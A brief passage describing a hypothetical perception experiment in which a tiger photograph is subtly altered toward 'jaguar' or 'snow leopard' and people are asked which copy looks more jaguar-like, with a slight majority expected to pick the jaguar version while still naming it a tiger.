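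One could alter the tiger photograph once towards "jaguar" and once towards "snow leopard", then ask people which copy looks more like a jaguar. Based on the results so far, between 52 and 57 percent might pick the jaguar copy. Nearly all of them would still say "tiger" if asked what the animal was.
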